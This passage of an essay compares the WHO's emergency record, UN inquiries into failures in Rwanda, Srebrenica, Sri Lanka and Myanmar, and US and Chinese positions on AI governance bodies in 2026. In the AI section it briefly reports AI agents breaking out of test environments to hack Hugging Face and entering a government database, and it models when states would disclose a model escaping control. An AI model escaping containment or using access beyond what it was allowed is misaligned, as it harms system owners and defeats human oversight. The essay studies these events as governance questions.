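The Independent Panel concludes that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also thinks WHO should have told countries to assume that the disease was spreading between people, instead of warning that it might be. But it blames much of this on the regulations, which it says "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". WHO can send investigators only with the host country's permission and often has to negotiate at length to get it.

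The panel reserves its harshest finding for governments, calling February 2020 a "lost month" in which most countries waited to see what would happen. WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases, and many governments took serious action only around then. If WHO had declared an emergency on 22 January, governments would have had eight more days. But they wasted much of the 41 days between the actual declaration and 11 March, so an earlier warning might have changed little. A summary of a related chronology, *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, also reports that most countries acted only after the virus had spread widely within their borders.

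The panel found that many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, which was part of the problem. Poverty did not fully explain the problem either. The United States had the highest overall score in one index of readiness for epidemics, and neither that index nor WHO's own measures predicted which countries would do well.

### Coordination and conflicting interests

Benvenisti explains this record by separating two kinds of problem. In a coordination problem, countries want a common rule and gain by following it, as with a standard name for a disease. They need good information but hardly any enforcement. In a cooperation problem, each country can gain by cheating while the others comply, for example by hiding an outbreak to protect its trade, closing its borders too early or hoarding medical supplies. An agency that deals with such problems needs to monitor its members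 and enforce its rules.

Benvenisti argues that WHO's founders gave it an expert staff and a mandate to advise because they thought of health as a coordination problem. He considers epidemics among the hardest cooperation problems, because they affect trade and politics as well as health, they are too infrequent for countries to build up trust, and some countries are far more vulnerable than others. He therefore wants an agency with intrusive powers and blames member states for refusing to create one.

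An example with invented numbers shows why a government might hide an outbreak. Suppose reporting it costs the country 10 in lost trade and tourism, while staying silent carries a 70% chance that the outbreak dies out at no cost and a 30% chance that it grows and costs the country 20. The expected cost of silence is 6, so the government keeps quiet, even if a larger outbreak would cost the neighbours 100.

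A stronger WHO could change this calculation. If it exposed half of all hidden outbreaks, and each exposed country lost 15 in trust and trade, the expected loss from silence would rise to 10.5 and reporting would become the better choice. Insurance would also work. If a scheme paid 5 to any country that reported promptly, the loss from reporting would be only 5. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested exploring such insurance, and poor countries would probably accept it more readily than inspectors.

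SARS does not fit Benvenisti's theory well, because WHO got countries to cooperate in 2003 without the powers that Benvenisti calls for. It succeeded partly because modern outbreaks are hard to hide. Taiwan's email in 2019 did not depend on inspections either. The distribution of vaccines, which stronger inspection rights would not have improved, is a better example of the conflict Benvenisti describes. By spring 2021 several rich countries and the European Union had secured enough doses for twice their populations. COVAX, the scheme that WHO and its partners had launched to share vaccines, had shipped 30 million doses by mid-March, against an initial target of 2 billion by the end of the year.

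### Whether more formal power made a difference

The table compares the three epidemics. For SARS and COVID-19, it shows the number of days from when WHO first heard of the outbreak to its main alarm. For Ebola, the count starts from Guinea's announcement of the outbreak.

| | SARS, 2003 | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulations in force | 1969 version | 2005 version | 2005 version |
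| Days to main alarm | About 29 | 138 | 30 |
| Emergency resources | Small staff and borrowed experts | Budget cut by half | New emergencies programme and contingency fund |
| Director-general | Brundtland, about to leave | Chan, in her last term | Tedros, able to seek a second term |
| Affected governments | China hid the extent of the outbreak for months | Three fragile states played it down | China shared partial information within days |
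| Other governments | Largely followed WHO's advice | More than 40 imposed extra restrictions | Most waited until March |

Comparing Ebola with COVID-19 is more informative than comparing SARS with Ebola, because WHO worked under the same regulations in both epidemics. WHO did better during SARS, before it had formal powers, than during Ebola, but that is weak evidence that such powers are useless. It raised the alarm more than four times as fast in 2020 as it had over Ebola, although the affected country was now a great power. Between the two epidemics, WHO had created a single programme for health emergencies in 2016, and its members had agreed to set up a fund for early responses. Staff had also learned from the Ebola reviews that governments punish late warnings as well as false alarms. This favours the view that a secretariat's organisation and leadership matter even when its powers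 do not change.

The diseases explain some of the difference too. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small, whereas a new coronavirus immediately reminded people of SARS. The diseases explain even more of the difference in outcomes. People with SARS were most infectious once they were clearly ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms or without ever having any, so Brundtland's methods would probably not have stopped it. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the sick and the dead, which makes it easier to contain, so the delay in 2014 is more clearly WHO's own failure.

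WHO was much gentler with China in 2020 than in 2003. Tedros publicly praised the Chinese response, whereas WHO under Brundtland had shamed the government. China had become far more powerful, which fits the obstruction theory. But China had also disclosed more, the new regulations required WHO to consult China, and Tedros may have thought that praise was the best way to get a team into Wuhan. The change of tone alone does not show which of these mattered most.

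The Independent Panel wants future directors-general to serve one seven-year term, so that they do not have to court governments for re-election. Brundtland's boldness supports this idea, but Chan's record counts against it. In 2014 she was reluctant to offend three of WHO's weaker members even though she could not stand again.

WHO has never had the right to enter a country at short notice or publish whatever it learns, so none of the three epidemics tested these powers, which Benvenisti and the Independent Panel consider the most important. The record does show that the power to declare an emergency achieves little if the director-general is afraid to use it or governments ignore the declaration. *The WHO in the Age of the Coronavirus* also gives a mixed diagnosis, listing overdependence on states, inflexible emergency declarations and bureaucratic pathologies.

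### The amended regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The Independent Panel counted at least 11 panels and commissions on pandemic preparedness since 2009, whose 16 reports led to few of the changes they proposed. Governments did more after COVID-19, amending the regulations in 2024 and adopting a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in 2025.

The amended regulations took effect in September 2025, though not for the United States, which had rejected them. They add a level of alarm above the existing one, called a "pandemic emergency", and set up a committee to help countries carry out their obligations. The new level might have made governments take notice in February 2020. It would not have helped with Ebola, where the review panel wanted a lower level that WHO could use sooner. WHO still needs a country's consent to send investigators and cannot punish governments that hide outbreaks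 or ban travel against its advice.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, deals mainly with unequal access to vaccines and treatments. Its central bargain is in an annex on sharing pathogens. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. This is a sensible answer to a cooperation problem because, like the insurance payment in the example above, it gives countries a reason to disclose instead of relying on threats.

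Governments have not finished the annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they do. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and even which pathogens the system would cover. That month, one of the agreement's architects warned about the effect of further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS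 Annex* (2026) reports that members now aim to put the annex to their governing body in May 2027.

Even a completed agreement would leave the faults of January 2020 largely in place. It gives WHO's secretariat no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or changes to national law. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO and did not take part in adopting the agreement, which may limit how many doses the bargain can deliver. Members have most readily accepted reforms that take away little of their sovereignty, such as a better emergency staff and higher dues. The improvement between 2014 and 2020 suggests that these reforms are worth having. But Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, co-chairs of the Independent Panel, wrote in *No time to gamble* (2024) that reform was moving too slowly to make COVID-19 the last pandemic of its kind.

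## Official inquiries into failures of the United Nations

The panels that reviewed WHO's work on Ebola and COVID-19 had access to the agency's own files and staff, which outside researchers rarely get. The UN has produced similar reviews of its failures to protect civilians in Rwanda, Srebrenica, Sri Lanka and Myanmar. In each place the UN had people present and plenty of warning. All four reviews blame both the staff and the member states, and three of them describe how the two failures were connected. Officials often asked for less than they thought necessary because they expected members to refuse more.

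### Who investigates, and what they can read

Secretaries-general commissioned three of these reviews and issued the fourth themselves. In 1999 Kofi Annan appointed Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, to investigate the UN's actions during the genocide in Rwanda, alongside a former South Korean foreign minister and a retired Nigerian general. They had six months and unrestricted access to UN documents and staff. The UN published their report that December (United Nations, 1999). Annan, who chose the investigators, was also one of their witnesses because he had run the UN's peacekeeping department during the genocide.

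The General Assembly requested the review of Srebrenica, which Annan issued as his own report. His successor, Ban Ki-moon, set up a panel on Sri Lanka under Charles Petrie, a former UN official. It reviewed about 7,000 documents, according to UN News' *Following report on activities in Sri Lanka war, Ban determined to strengthen*. Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, carried out the much smaller review of Myanmar alone. ARTICLE 19 (2019), a free-expression group, complained that it involved no field visits and excluded individual accountability.

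A secretary-general who picks the investigators, writes their instructions and controls publication can protect the secretariat. The UN published Petrie (2012), *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action*, with some passages blacked out. HuffPost UK's *What If the UN Had Spoken Out on Sri Lanka?* reports that the UN also removed the executive summary. The summary, reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *Sri Lanka:Decision-making across the UN was dominated by a culture of trade-offs*, was blunter than the main text. It found that "many" senior staff in Colombo did not see preventing the killing of civilians as their responsibility, while the main text used "some".

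The inquiries are also biased in favour of member states, because investigators can read the UN's cables but see a government's files only if it offers them. Carlsson's team invited comments from countries that had sent troops, but left the wider analysis of national policies to others. As a result, these reports can often name the official who softened a statement and say when it happened, but they tend to describe governments' conduct as a lack of "political will". This makes it easy to overestimate the secretariat's share of the blame.

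### Rwanda from January to April 1994

The UN sent a peacekeeping force, UNAMIR, to Rwanda in late 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel army, the Rwandese Patriotic Front. On 11 January 1994 its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, a militia of government supporters. The informant had orders to register everyone in the capital, Kigali, who belonged to the Tutsi minority, and he suspected that the militia meant to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in twenty minutes. The militia also planned to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its battalion. The informant had offered to show Dallaire a hidden store of at least 135 weapons, and Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours.

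Headquarters judged that the operation went beyond UNAMIR's mandate and stopped Dallaire in a cable sent in Annan's name and signed by his deputy, Iqbal Riza. It instructed Dallaire and the UN's political envoy, Jacques-Roger Booh Booh, to take the information to Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and to brief the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. Habyarimana promised to investigate but never reported back. The head of his party reportedly responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons. In February, UNAMIR again asked for permission to seize arms, and headquarters again insisted that the mission could only support the Rwandan police.

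On 6 April attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane, and massacres of Tutsi and opposition politicians began within hours. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium decided to bring its troops home and lobbied the Security Council to withdraw the whole force. Nigeria proposed strengthening UNAMIR instead. On 14 April Riza gave the Council a choice between keeping the force for three weeks without the Belgians and cutting it to a small presence at once. The secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, added reinforcement as a third option in a report dated 20 April. The Council voted unanimously the next day to reduce the force from about 2,500 to about 270. The genocide lasted roughly a hundred days and killed around 800,000 people.

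### The Secretariat's share of the blame

The Carlsson inquiry identified the "overriding failure" as a lack of resources and will, and it traced both to the planning of the mission. Dallaire's reconnaissance team had estimated that Rwanda needed 4,500 troops. Officials in New York thought the Council would never agree, so Boutros-Ghali recommended 2,548. The inquiry judged that they were probably right about the Council, since the United States had suggested a symbolic 100 and France thought 1,000 would be enough. American amendments also weakened the mandate on disarming civilians, and headquarters later gave this as its reason for forbidding the raid.

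The inquiry did not criticise officials for reading the mandate as preventing UNAMIR from seizing weapons, but it was much harder on what followed. Annan and Riza did not brief Boutros-Ghali about the January cable, and nobody told the full Council. Given their reading of the mandate, officials should have asked the Council to change it, and the inquiry found no evidence that they did. In late March headquarters also removed a request for 48 more military observers from a report before sending it to the Council.

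Michael Barnett, who worked at the American mission to the UN in 1994 and later co-wrote the theory of bureaucratic pathologies, goes further in *Eyewitness to a Genocide* (2002), arguing that the Secretariat withheld the case for intervention when it mattered most. Officials described the killing as chaos and civil war, and did not pass on Dallaire's view that a stronger force could stop it. Barnett argues that they were protecting the UN from another disaster like Somalia, where peacekeepers had died in 1993, and that their rules about neutrality and consent made withholding the case seem responsible.

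The cables support much of this. On 8 April UNAMIR described a "very well planned" campaign of terror led by the Presidential Guard, yet both options Riza presented a week later depended on a ceasefire, as if the problem were a war between two armies. But the Council knew about the killings. Belgium's ambassador wrote to it on 13 April about "widespread massacres", and Nigeria presented its draft for a stronger force the same day. Members still had no argument from the Secretariat that reinforcement would work.

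The omissions also mattered least to the states with the most influence. UNAMIR had been briefing the American, French and Belgian ambassadors since January, and Belgium's foreign minister had asked for a stronger mandate in February. The Council's elected members, by contrast, depended on the Secretariat, and several told Carlsson's team that they had learned from charities, not from UN officials, that this was a genocide. Better briefings might have given Nigeria more allies, but Washington would have learned little from them that it could not already have known.

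American reluctance to support peacekeeping in Rwanda is well documented. On 15 April the United States initially told the Council that it would accept only a withdrawal, because it saw no useful role for peacekeepers there. In May it tried to make reinforcement depend on the consent of the Rwandan parties and to postpone most of the deployment. Other states were reluctant too. Britain argued, citing Somalia, that such missions could quickly go wrong, and the great majority of UN members offered no troops or equipment.

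### What a bolder Secretariat could have changed

Boutros-Ghali became bolder on 29 April, when he asked the Council to reconsider its decision and to think about using force. By then an estimated 200,000 people were dead. The Council took 18 days to authorise 5,500 troops, and the Secretariat then spent weeks asking governments for soldiers, with little success. The full force arrived months later. Yet in April four countries had flown in soldiers within days to evacuate foreigners, and in June France quickly found thousands of troops for its own operation. Governments had troops but would not put them under UN command in Rwanda. A stronger appeal in mid-April would probably have met much the same response.

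Officials had more freedom in earlier, smaller decisions. In November 1993 Dallaire sent headquarters draft rules of engagement that allowed his troops to use force against crimes such as the killing of refugees. Headquarters never formally answered. Clear approval would have required no new troops, although Dallaire might still have lacked the means to act on it. Seizing 135 weapons would not have prevented the genocide, as the inquiry acknowledges, but forbidding the seizure showed the militia that UNAMIR would not act.

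Rwanda's government had taken one of the Council's elected seats that January, and Secretariat officials told the inquiry that this limited what they felt able to report to the full Council. That is a weak excuse for not sharing the cable, since headquarters had already ordered Dallaire to give the information to Rwanda's president.

The inquiry judged that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop the massacres or at least limit them. That seems optimistic for the force UNAMIR had. UNAMIR had received eight of the 22 armoured vehicles it requested, and only five were roadworthy. Its Bangladeshi contingent stopped responding to orders within days. Even so, soldiers could protect people by staying where they were. About 2,000 civilians sheltered with Belgian peacekeepers at a technical school in Kigali. When the Belgians left on 11 April, the militia and soldiers waiting outside killed many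 of the civilians. A bolder Secretariat could probably have saved thousands of lives, but stopping the genocide would have required at least one capable state to send troops or keep them there.

### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a Muslim enclave that the Security Council had declared a "safe area" two years earlier, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Annan (2000), in *Srebrenica Tragedy Will Forever Haunt United Nations History, Says Secretary-General*, described the victims as people "who had been led to believe" that the UN would keep them safe.

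The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) spreads the blame widely. The Security Council sent peacekeepers to a country still at war because its members could not agree on anything more forceful. The UN's commander estimated that deterring attacks on the safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council approved about 7,600. The Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had some 150 fighting men against about 2,000 Serbs with armour and artillery. The battalion never fired directly at the attackers, and according to the report, events might have gone differently if it had.

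Annan's report also acknowledges that his own staff were wrong to declare repeatedly that they wanted to use air power only as a last resort, when the threat of air strikes was nearly all they had. It criticises an institutional ideology of impartiality that persisted even during attempted genocide. This supports Barnett and Finnemore's view that UN staff applied their neutrality rules to situations the rules did not fit. Because Annan had headed peacekeeping during this disaster too, the admission was against his own interest, which makes it more credible than his criticism of governments.

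### Sri Lanka and Myanmar

In Sri Lanka the UN had a country team for aid and development but no peacekeepers. Between August 2008 and May 2009 the government finished its war against the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, while at least 360,000 civilians crowded into a shrinking area under shellfire. Nearly 280,000 survivors ended up in military-run camps.

The Petrie panel found that a "culture of trade-offs" dominated the UN's decisions. Senior staff kept quiet about violations because they believed this was the only way to get aid convoys through. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN slams its own response to Sri Lanka's civil war*, top officials in the country worked to remove casualty figures from statements and dismissed their staff's counts as unverified, although the method was rigorous. A redacted passage of the panel's report, reproduced in TamilNet's *Blacked-out Portions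 of Charles Petrie’s Report* (2015), describes a meeting at headquarters on 12 March at which several senior officials did the same.

Petrie's panel rejected the idea that the UN had to choose between speaking out and delivering aid, because it had enough separate offices to do both. This is only partly convincing, since a government angry with the UN's human rights office can retaliate against the UN's food convoys, much as Bangladesh could restrict UNHCR's access to the refugee camps. But the staff's silence in Sri Lanka achieved little, as the Sri Lankan government went on obstructing aid.

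The UN was also badly organised for the job. Several offices in New York and Geneva had overlapping responsibilities, and the most senior post in Sri Lanka ranked too low for its duties. Member states gave the staff little help and did not formally consider the conflict until it was over. The panel concluded that these states had failed to support the standards of protection they had set themselves, as Sri Lanka Brief's *UN Internal Review* shows.

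Rosenthal reached similar conclusions about Myanmar, where the UN failed to prevent the army's attacks on the Rohingya in 2017. UN News (2019) reports that he found "systemic and structural failures" that prevented a unified strategy. Some officials favoured quiet diplomacy with the government, others wanted public criticism, and no senior official settled the disagreement. He also held the Security Council partly responsible because it had not given the Secretariat enough support.

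The table lists the main causes that each inquiry names.

| Inquiry | Mandate, structure and resources | Secretariat and field staff | Member states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda (Carlsson) | Narrow mandate with no fallback; small, badly equipped force | Cut the troop request; kept the January warning from the Council; treated genocide as a broken ceasefire | Refused troops; Belgium withdrew; the Council cut the force and was slow to rebuild it |
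| Srebrenica (Annan) | "Safe area" without the means to defend it | Clung to impartiality; discouraged the use of air power | Could not agree on force; approved under a quarter of the troops needed for deterrence |
| Sri Lanka (Petrie) | Team suited to development work; overlapping offices | Traded silence for access; played down casualty figures | Held no formal meeting; gave little political support |
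| Myanmar (Rosenthal) | Structure that prevented a unified strategy | Split between quiet diplomacy and public criticism | Gave too little support through the Council |

### Why the same faults came back

Carlsson's team recommended in 1999 that the Council should receive proposals based on what a mission needs, not on what officials think members will accept. In 2012, Petrie's panel found that headquarters had told governments "what it perceived Member States wanted to hear". According to HuffPost UK, the panel's report also acknowledged that the UN had not learned some of the lessons of Rwanda. Ban responded with Human Rights up Front, a programme that was supposed to make staff speak up earlier and had been running for more than three years when the Rohingya fled.

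Forgetting partly explains this, since staff move on and the Council did not meet to discuss the Carlsson report until four months after it came out (United Nations, 2000). But the fault recurred under three secretaries-general, with different people committing it in very different countries. If poor leadership were the main cause, results should have varied more. Either the secretariat's culture persists as staff change, or something outside the secretariat keeps producing the same behaviour.

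Staff incentives point to the second possibility. An official who publishes casualty figures may lose access, a visa or the goodwill of an important member, while one who stays quiet rarely suffers. The inquiries did little to change this. Rosenthal's excluded individual accountability altogether, and none gave officials new protection from governments. Petrie's panel designed its recommendations to be "politically feasible and resource neutral", so it too adjusted its advice to what members would accept. That was probably sensible if it wanted any of the advice adopted, but it left members free to behave as before.

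Like other studies of disasters, the four reports cannot show how often governments back down when UN officials speak up, because the UN doesn't commission inquiries into crises where that happens.

### How an expected veto changes what staff propose

A Security Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not block it. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put a country on the agenda. In 2006 the Council put Myanmar on its agenda over China's objections. When the United States and Britain proposed a resolution criticising Myanmar's government a few months later, China and Russia vetoed it. UN officials who dealt with Myanmar in the following decade had good reason to expect little from the Council.

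In April 1994, Nigeria dropped the idea of a stronger force for Rwanda when it saw that support was lacking. Nobody put the idea to a vote that month, so no permanent member vetoed it. A count of vetoes would miss this case and the 2003 draft resolution on invading Iraq, which was also not put to a vote. In the files, a researcher would mostly find officials cutting their own requests.

Suppose that officials can propose a strong mission worth 10 or a weak one worth 4, and that the Council is certain to approve the weak one. If the Council rejects the strong mission, the delay leaves them with something worth only 1. If they think the strong proposal has a 30% chance of approval, it is worth 3.7 on average (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1), so they propose the weak one. If the real chance is 40%, the strong proposal is worth 4.6 and they have made the wrong choice. They will not find out, because they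 never send the strong proposal to the Council. Officials who were right to expect a great power to object can therefore remain cautious after it would no longer do so, and their caution is then a bad habit of the secretariat.

Sri Lanka may be an example. No permanent member could have vetoed a formal Security Council meeting, which needed only nine votes, but Petrie's panel found the Council deeply ambivalent about holding one. UN officials briefed the Council mainly on humanitarian needs, which made it easier for members to leave Sri Lanka off the agenda. It is hard to know whether nine members would have voted for a meeting if the Secretariat had shown them the casualty figures.

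There is less doubt about Rwanda. Washington had proposed 100 troops, so the officials who cut Dallaire's figure of 4,500 were responding to a stated position, and most of the blame for the small force belongs to the member states. The Secretariat could still have sent the Council both numbers. Boutros-Ghali had done this for Bosnia's safe areas months before, reporting both the estimate of 34,000 troops and the option of 7,600. The Council still chose the smaller figure, so Srebrenica got no more soldiers, but there was a public record of who had made that decision.

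## How the United States and China have treated new AI bodies

UN officials often had to guess what the great powers would refuse. Anyone proposing an international AI agency in late 2026 has to guess less, because the United States and China have both stated their positions publicly. The United States rejects global governance of AI. China supports a role for the UN and has also founded its own organisation. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, without involving any agency.

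### The bodies that exist

The table lists the main arrangements in early December 2026, including one that is still only a proposal.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Assess the evidence on AI and its risks |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, charities and researchers | Discuss AI governance once a year |
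| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation and global governance |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Discuss risks and benefits, and warn of incidents |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | Agree on principles for keeping AI under human control |

According to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus, which means the United States did not use its right to demand a vote. The same resolution set up the scientific panel. The Dialogue, which cannot make rules, first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. Their successors will try to reach common understandings at the next meeting, in New York in May 2027.

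The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. In Geneva, for example, the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! reported more agreement on giving every country access to AI, and suggested that the Dialogue could produce real commitments there. In their statements, delegations said little about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security.

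The scientific panel has already written about one such threat. In July 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the evaluator METR published its own investigation of the break-in. The panel described the episode in a brief released as the General Assembly opened in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That was quick for a UN body, but it doesn't show that the panel could detect an incident that a company or government wanted to hide.

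WAICO is the only one of the five that its founders intend to be a full international agency. Ministers and other representatives signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and try to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

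Those aims are too broad to show what WAICO will do. Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not mention how members will vote, who will pay or whether there will be inspections. The answers will largely determine whether WAICO is an independent agency or an instrument of Chinese policy. If China provides most of the money as well as the headquarters, it could have great influence even if each member has one vote, as the history of earmarked funds at WHO suggests.

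### The American objections

American officials set out their reasons at a conference in Washington on 25 June 2026, three weeks before the signing in Shanghai. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, called AI governance through the UN or WAICO a "myth". He argued that companies, not governments, had built the most advanced American technology, and that no state-directed rival could keep up with free-market countries working together. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict. He presented a declaration to that effect, and Landau said more than 20 countries supported it.

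President Donald Trump repeated the refusal in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He promised that the United States would lead safely and responsibly and that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them.

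The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which called the meeting, argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to expertise that can be misused in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He argued that rapid progress in AI does not in itself justify international controls, according to *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

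Competition with China is another reason. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

The argument about growth is stronger than the argument that companies built the technology and know the most about it. Companies' knowledge is a reason for any agency to hire people from the industry, but governments agreed on what equipment oil tankers must carry even though private companies built those ships. The argument about growth is better because a badly designed agency could delay useful products for little gain in safety, though it is weaker against an agency that only collected reports of incidents.

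The argument about China is the hardest to answer. It is an example of the worry about relative gains that Mearsheimer described, and it clearly applies if the United States slows down alone. A limit on both countries would answer part of it, provided each could check that the other was complying. But even a well-enforced limit would let the country that is behind catch up to the limit while the leader waited. A government that cares mainly about its lead would therefore need some compensation to accept such a limit.

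The American position has also been stable. Kratsios told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The break-in at Hugging Face ten months later did not change that position. On the day Kratsios spoke to the Security Council in 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. These two incidents give little reason to expect that the next serious one will bring the United States into a global agency.

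### What China supports

China took the opposite position at the Security Council and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Five days later, its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, as Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

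None of these statements, nor Xinhua's account of the WAICO agreement, includes an offer to give inspectors access to a Chinese laboratory, data centre or model. The United States has made no such offer at the UN either, but it has not claimed to want international oversight. Until China says what it would open and to whom, it gives up little by supporting oversight, because it already has a veto in the Security Council and the Global Dialogue is only a forum for discussion.

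Supporting the UN also benefits China in ways unrelated to safety. Every member has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries, and many of them want access to AI more than limits on it. China can take their side at the UN while the United States argues against the whole process. China may still be sincere, but its statements so far aren't enough to tell, because a government worried about AI and one that only wanted influence would both have reasons to make them.

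China calls the UN the main channel but has founded a separate organisation, WAICO, which is a little odd. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, so he evidently did not treat WAICO as a hostile rival. But WAICO gives China another forum, with members already signed up, if the UN process stalls or turns against Chinese interests. The group of countries behind Helberg's declaration could give the United States a similar alternative.

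### Warnings without an agency

The United States opposes global governance of AI but is willing to talk to China. On 20 September, Bessent announced that the United States was proposing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers needed more transparency between them. They kept American controls on chip exports out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington on 23 September, the same day Kratsios was in New York warning against global governance.

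By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

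They agreed within a week partly because they left much undecided. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. WHO's regulations, by contrast, give governments four criteria and a deadline for reporting an outbreak.

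Bessent expected the next round of talks, due in November, to cover more than alerts. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to share AI testing methods. He also hoped to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention these subjects.

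The channel is likely to be most useful for incidents that the other country could mistake for an attack, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese network. Telling Beijing would do Washington 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. Silence would do no harm unless China found the intrusion and took it for an attack, which would do 100 units. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected harm from silence is 10, so Washington does better to send a warning. Suppose instead that the model escapes its developer's control but never leaves American computers. If the chance of a misunderstanding is only 1%, the expected harm from silence is 1, less than the 4 from a warning, so Washington keeps quiet.

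So the channel could work well for incidents that might start a conflict, even without inspectors or penalties, because both countries want to avoid conflict. It would probably miss many incidents that show whether companies can control their models. It also does nothing directly for third countries such as Australia, whose database an OpenAI model entered during a training exercise in June. An agency that collected reports from everyone could pass on what it learned, although its members would have the same reasons not to report incidents.

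The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that their relationship now defines relations between the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). An agency's staff would remain when leaders changed or quarrelled. Nobody has yet described a permanent staff for this dialogue, so a dispute over trade or Taiwan could end it quickly.

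When a reporter asked whether the dialogue marked a move towards the American approach, China's foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN was the main channel and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. The two approaches can coexist, but the dialogue weakens one argument for an agency. If each great power can get the information it most needs directly from the other, it has less reason to accept inspections to get it.

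### Britain's Manchester Compact

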